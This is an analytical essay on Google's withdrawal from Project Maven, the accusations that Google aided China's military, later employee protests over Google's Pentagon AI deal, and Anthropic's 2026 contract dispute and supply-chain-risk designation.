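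The protest is good evidence that Google's staff did not object only to helping their own government, but it does not fully rebut Work's criticism. The employees were protesting censorship and surveillance, not research reaching the Chinese army, and they had not yet protested when Work spoke.

Work's charge in one way fits Google's leaders better than its employees, since the leaders had both approved the center and decided to leave Maven. But they had never adopted the employees' principle. Greene had given a business reason for leaving Maven, and the AI Principles ruled out weapons but not basic research that someone else might misuse. Executives who want to calm their staff and also do business in China can pursue both aims without contradicting themselves. Critics still had good reason to object to those aims, since Google was developing Dragonfly in secret while Work was speaking.

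### Two ways to become consistent

Even if Work was right about all three premises, his argument would not show that Google should have stayed in Maven. The employees could have resolved the inconsistency either by dropping their objection to Maven or by asking Google to close the Beijing center. When Work imagined them saying "maybe we shouldn't do that", he was referring to the center.

By the end of 2019, Google's Maven contract had run out and it had disbanded its center in Beijing. This removed the inconsistency Work had complained of, but the Pentagon still did not have Google's help with drone video. To argue from the Beijing center that Google should help with Maven, Work needed a further claim, such as that an American company should help its own country's military first, or that China's progress made Maven more urgent. He could have argued for either even if Google had never hired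 anyone in China.

### The accusations of 2019

In 2019 more powerful officials repeated the charge in stronger terms but added little evidence. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 14 March, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that at least indirectly benefited the Chinese government. Acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan would not say "refuse" and spoke of "a lack of willingness". General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking US officer, also testified. According to the transcript in *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019), published by Hawley's office, Dunford first agreed that Google's work indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then a few sentences later called it "more of a direct benefit" without giving an example.

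Dunford explained himself a week later at a Washington think tank, as Defense One's *'This is Not About Me and Google,' Says Dunford* (2019) reported. He said that a company doing business in China would typically need to have a Communist Party cell, and that this would lead to the company's intellectual property reaching the Chinese military. Work had mentioned only military-civil fusion. Dunford also warned, with all technology companies in mind, that American technology would help the Chinese government control its own people. Officials could plausibly use a party cell to find out what a company is doing, but Dunford did not show that Google's center had one or that anything had passed through it.

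Soon after the hearing, President Trump dropped any suggestion that the help was indirect and tweeted that Google was "helping China and their military, but not the U.S." He offered no evidence, and the second half was wrong, because Google was still doing other work for the Pentagon and its Maven contract was only then running out. Google replied, "We are not working with the Chinese military," and listed its work with the US government on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Dunford and Trump both spoke with Sundar Pichai in late March, after which Trump announced that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military". Google's denial was a fair reply to Trump, but it did not address Work's claim, which was that Google's research would end up with the Chinese military, not that Google worked with it.

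Peter Thiel, a technology investor and Trump supporter who had put money into the AI company DeepMind before Google bought it, went furthest. At a conservative conference in Washington on 14 July, he asked whether foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's AI work, and whether this was why the company had made the "seemingly treasonous decision to work with the Chinese military". According to Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's 'Seemingly Treasonous' Acts*, he contrasted Google's attempt to bring its search engine back to China with its lapsed Pentagon contract. Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here's What He Doesn't Get* (2019) found no evidence behind at least two of his three questions, and judged that the third misrepresented what Google was doing. Thiel also had a business interest in the matter, having co-founded Palantir, the company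 that Maven's chief turned to when Google left.

Two days after the speech, Trump tweeted that Thiel thought Google "should be investigated for treason" and that the Trump administration would take a look. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) called Thiel's remark unsubstantiated, and Google said the allegations were baseless. On 24 July the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that he and Trump had looked into the matter and knew of no work by Google with the Chinese government that raised concerns. Hendel (2019) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump's 'treason' probe threat* that Mnuchin described Google's work in China as "very minimal" and limited to open-source projects.

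Mnuchin's statement is only weak evidence against Thiel, because it rested at least partly on what Pichai had told Mnuchin and Trump. It is even weaker evidence against Work, who was also worried about open research. Two days later, Trump tweeted that there "may or may not be" security concerns, and Reuters' *Trump warns Google after Treasury chief says no concerns on China* (2019) noted that Trump offered no evidence of a problem.

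Thiel (2019) then moved closer to Work's argument in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, an article for The New York Times. He wrote that Xi had added fusion to the Communist Party's constitution in 2017, and that the principle "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the army. If that were true, Work's "anything" would be largely justified. But a party can write a principle into its constitution without having a working system for handing over every result, and Kania and Laskai found that Chinese law did not explicitly require companies to take part in fusion.

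Thiel also quoted Ash Carter, who had been defense secretary while Work was deputy. Carter had said that people who work in China cannot tell whether their project is for the military. This claim is weaker than Work's and much easier to defend. Google's employees had made a similar point about Maven. They knew the project was for the military, but not how the military would eventually use it.

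## What technology companies owe to national defense

Regardless of what Google was doing in Beijing, Work and several Pentagon officials thought that companies in a democracy ought to help its armed forces. The employees who opposed Project Maven thought they could refuse to build tools of war. Google's leaders decided that the company would work with the military within limits it set for itself. Some officials thought the government had to earn companies' help.

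In the reported remarks, Work criticized Google for leaving Project Maven but did not ask anyone to force it to stay. MeriTalk quotes him as hopeful that "we're able to convince people that this will actually save lives". His criticism treated helping the military as something Google ought to do, which is compatible with opposing a law that would require it. In 2026 the Pentagon went well beyond persuasion in a dispute with another company, Anthropic.

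### Helping a democracy's military

Josh Marcuse gave a fuller argument than Work did for helping the military. He was executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and other outsiders that advises the Pentagon. According to Defense One, he told the summit that democracies had to defend themselves against adversaries who would use AI, and that he did not want to "show up to a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon".

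A country's need for good weapons doesn't by itself oblige any particular company to supply them. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, argued in an interview with the Center for Public Integrity that skilled technologists should help anyway. He said AI was coming to warfare whatever Google decided, so the question was which American technologists would build it. If the best ones refused, the Pentagon would pay "somebody who is far less capable", whose mistakes could put young soldiers in danger. On this view, an engineer who worries about errant strikes has a reason to take the job.

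Lynch's argument shows that somebody capable should help, but Amazon and Microsoft were already working on Maven. It also depends on the military using the software well. An engineer who thinks the government is fighting an unjust war will not want to make its weapons more accurate or its analysts faster, even if that government was elected. Many of Google's engineers are not American, and though they may care about defending democracy, they have no special duty to the Pentagon.

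### Refusing to build tools of war

The employees' best argument was about complicity. A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that executives answer to shareholders, while the rank and file "have to build the things" and feel morally complicit. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, argued in Fortune's *Inside Google's Civil War* that workers had to act because she saw few other structures "checking tech power".

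Some senior officials defended the employees' right to object. Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had worked in Silicon Valley and knew that many people there did not share his belief in "the primacy of national security". In C4ISRNET's *Why wasn't the Pentagon's tech guru surprised by Google Maven pushback?*, he says he and his colleagues were protecting the employees' right to disagree. General James Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, called dissent "part of being an American", according to Axios' *What we're reading*.

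But the letter's signers wanted the whole company to keep out of the project, not just to be excused from it themselves. Conscience is a good reason for an engineer to turn down a task or resign, but a weaker one for a small minority of the staff to decide for the rest, some of whom wanted to do the work. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, later said that some of Google's engineers on the project felt "a little bit ostracized" because others criticized them for working on it.

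The signers could reply that Google's executives settled the matter when they weighed the letter and made a business decision. The signers were trying to convince people, as Work was.

### Who should have talked to whom

Work also complained that nobody at Google had consulted the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying Google's employees "never talked to DOD, as I understand it". MeriTalk reports him as saying the company held no meetings with the department about leaving the project.

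Google and the military had talked constantly about the project itself, and Shanahan recalled "tremendous support" from the company's senior leaders down to its Maven team. So Work can only have been referring to the decision to leave, and he may well have been right about that.

But the complaint is weak as a criticism of the employees. Most of them had not heard of the contract until February 2018, and three months later Simonite reported that neither Google nor the Defense Department would say exactly what the company was doing for Maven. An employee who called the Pentagon would have been asking about work it refused to discuss.

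Shanahan blamed both sides for the secrecy. In November 2019, according to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'*, he said that perhaps the biggest lesson of Maven was the need for "transparency and a willingness to talk". He said "wild stories and assumptions" had spread because Google and the Pentagon had not explained the project. Pentagon officials had begun to see this much earlier, warning in an internal memo dated two days after Work's speech that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative".

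Marcuse thought companies should help, but he also thought the government must earn their cooperation. He argued that China could conscript experts, but that American engineers "have to choose to work with us", so the Pentagon should offer them a "meaningful, verifiable commitment". His board reviewed the ethics of military AI, and the Pentagon adopted ethical principles in February 2020.

More openness might not have kept Google in Maven, however. Shanahan still insisted in 2019 that it was not "a weapons project", although its founders had wanted AI for targeting. Telling Google's employees everything would have reassured those who imagined killer robots, but it would also have confirmed the fears of those who had guessed that the project was connected to targeting. The military also has to keep some operations secret, so even a well-informed supplier must accept part of the military's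 account on trust.

### The canary in the coal mine

General Holmes shared Work's fear that Google would be "a canary in the coal mine" and that other companies would follow it. Shanahan used the phrase too, but with some relief, because he thought it better for the dispute to come when it did than "on the verge of a conflict or a crisis".

Few companies followed Google, which also dropped out of the bidding for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. The clearest exception was Apple, which stopped the work on Google's old algorithms. More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over Google's share as soon as it announced its decision. Amazon and Microsoft carried on, although some Microsoft employees also objected to building technology for warfare. Palantir took on the display.

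Most AI companies had never worked for the Pentagon. In its report on the summit, Breaking Defense described bureaucracy as the main barrier, because most firms thought the Pentagon was too small and unprofitable a customer to justify complying with its rules. Govini's founder, Eric Gillespie, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the department. Mentioning "government customers" in a business plan was "the kiss of death" with leading investors.

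Gillespie had an interest in making the Pentagon an easier customer for companies like his. He also counted every company equally, though losing Google mattered more than never having worked with the hundredth firm on the list. Still, if he was right, 98 of the 100 were staying away from the Pentagon for reasons that had little to do with the protest at Google.

Defense work has since become much more lucrative. Maven's 2018 budget was $131 million. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, according to The Next Web. Manson told The Wire China that the military and Congress had made a deliberate effort to present defense work as "the patriotic position to take", and that friction with China had also helped change executives' minds.

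Google's withdrawal from Project Maven caused most of the lasting damage to its standing. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped the Maven contract eight years earlier.

### Work's later roles alongside Google figures

Work criticized Google but did not treat it as an enemy. He was already co-chairing a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security with Andrew Moore, a former Google employee who was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Later that year, Google Cloud hired Moore to replace Fei-Fei Li as head of its AI work. One former employee who had opposed Maven told Business Insider that the hire was "like a punch in the face" to those who had signed the letter. Moore had spoken of using drones and digital assistants in defense, but had also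 said people should keep "ultimate decision authority".

Work then became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on how to keep America's lead in AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. The two explained their proposals in July 2020 at an event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020). Schmidt wanted a civilian academy to train digital experts for government careers. Work proposed a reserve corps whose graduates would spend 38 days a year, for five years, helping agencies and military units use AI.

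Both schemes relied on volunteers. Schmidt thought there were plenty, because "people are patriotic" and lacked only a program that made sense to them. His answer to the talent shortage was optimistic, and it did not address engineers who understood a military program and refused to work on it.

### Google's return to defense work

Google's leaders never accepted that the company should stay out of defense. On stage with Shanahan in November 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said it had been right to "press the reset button" on Maven while the company worked out its AI Principles, but that this was a decision about "a discrete contract". He was also frustrated by doubts about Google's commitment to national security, eight months after General Dunford and President Trump had accused it of helping China's military. Walker said that Google was "eager to do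 more" and was seeking certification to handle classified data (Tucker, 2019, *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*).

In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them, Google removed the exclusions of weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. He argued, much as Marcuse had in 2018, that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win out. Hassabis has since insisted that the principles haven't changed, because Google still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. But under that test alone, employees can no longer tell in advance what the company will refuse, as they could with the original exclusions.

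In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a research fellow at the legal group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses.

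The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reported that more than 560 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military AI work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, less than a quarter of the number on the 2018 letter against Project Maven. This time Google did not give way, and its managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military.

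Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, but by Turner's account they never evaluated it. Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would not sign such a deal, and he left after it did. Dean also left in the summer, though he has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon.

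In C4ISRNET's *Why Google's Project Maven pullout is a moral hazard* (2018), Marcuse also urged critics of military AI to work with the government so that it would build in ethics and safety. Turner tried something similar inside Google. He did not ask the company to refuse all military work, and he consulted experts in military and surveillance law, but he got no binding limit into the contract. This is one disappointed man's account, though Bullock's reading of the terms supports it. Turner also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review, so objections inside the company still sometimes affect its decisions.

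Other employees left because they did not want to contribute at all. René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security at Google, called himself a pacifist in his farewell letter and wrote that he would not work for militaries "engaging in offensive warfare". Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that he would serve out his notice but immediately stop work on any AI system the deal might cover. He also feared that the Pentagon would use Google's products to surveil Europeans like himself. He did not blame colleagues who stayed, because he could live on the income from his tenured post at an Austrian university and many of them had no such job.

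Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. She had joined to work on AI for electricity grids. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to Google's contracts with Israel and the Pentagon, and did not want to help build technology that made it easier "to escalate the brutality of war". Her case shows that the principle of 2018 has become much harder to apply. Engineers could refuse to join the Maven team, which built a product for one military customer. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so people who improve it for schools or power companies also improve it for the Pentagon.

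Employees also have less power than they did. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened them and that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Manson found that technology companies had set up separate divisions for government work and hired veterans to staff them. Rivals had already signed similar agreements, so a refusal by Google would have hurt the Pentagon less than in 2018. It might have hurt Google far more, since Anthropic had just been hurt by refusing.

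### Anthropic's refusal of two uses

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first model of its kind on the department's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic and three rivals let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but was willing to keep supplying Claude for other military work.

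The case for such limits is that a company knows how its product fails and the law may lag behind what the product can do. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Limiting the government to "all lawful purposes" therefore gives little protection against it. A senior official replied that the two categories had large gray areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one.

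Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives to decide how the country fights, but that democratic objection also applies to the wording of a Pentagon contract. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) pointed out that companies and officials were settling these questions in contract negotiations because legislatures had not.

When Google left Maven, it stopped supplying new work for every part of the project, including uses that might have protected civilians. Anthropic refused two uses but kept Claude available for nearly everything, and the US military was still using it in operations against Iran after the dispute began. Anthropic therefore withheld much less by Work's standard of lives saved, but it had conceded most of what mattered to Google's employees in 2018, because it was willing to be in the business of war.

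A company that stays also has to know how the military is using its product, a problem Google avoided by leaving. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike on the school in Minab. For the Pentagon, a supplier that sets limits on use can be harder to deal with than one that leaves. Commanders had months to replace Google when its contract ran out, but they might discover one of Anthropic's limits in the middle of an operation.

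The government punished Anthropic's narrower refusal far more severely. It gave the company until Friday 27 February to accept its terms. When Anthropic refused, Trump announced that the Pentagon would stop working with it, and OpenAI signed a replacement deal on the day of the deadline. Any customer may switch suppliers, so this alone would not have been unusual. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to bar military contractors from "any commercial relations" with Anthropic, which depends on some of them for chips and computing power. He later dropped that threat, but the Pentagon did designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for firms tied to rivals such as China and Russia.

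Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to many other companies, because any company that updates its AI after delivery has some influence over it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.
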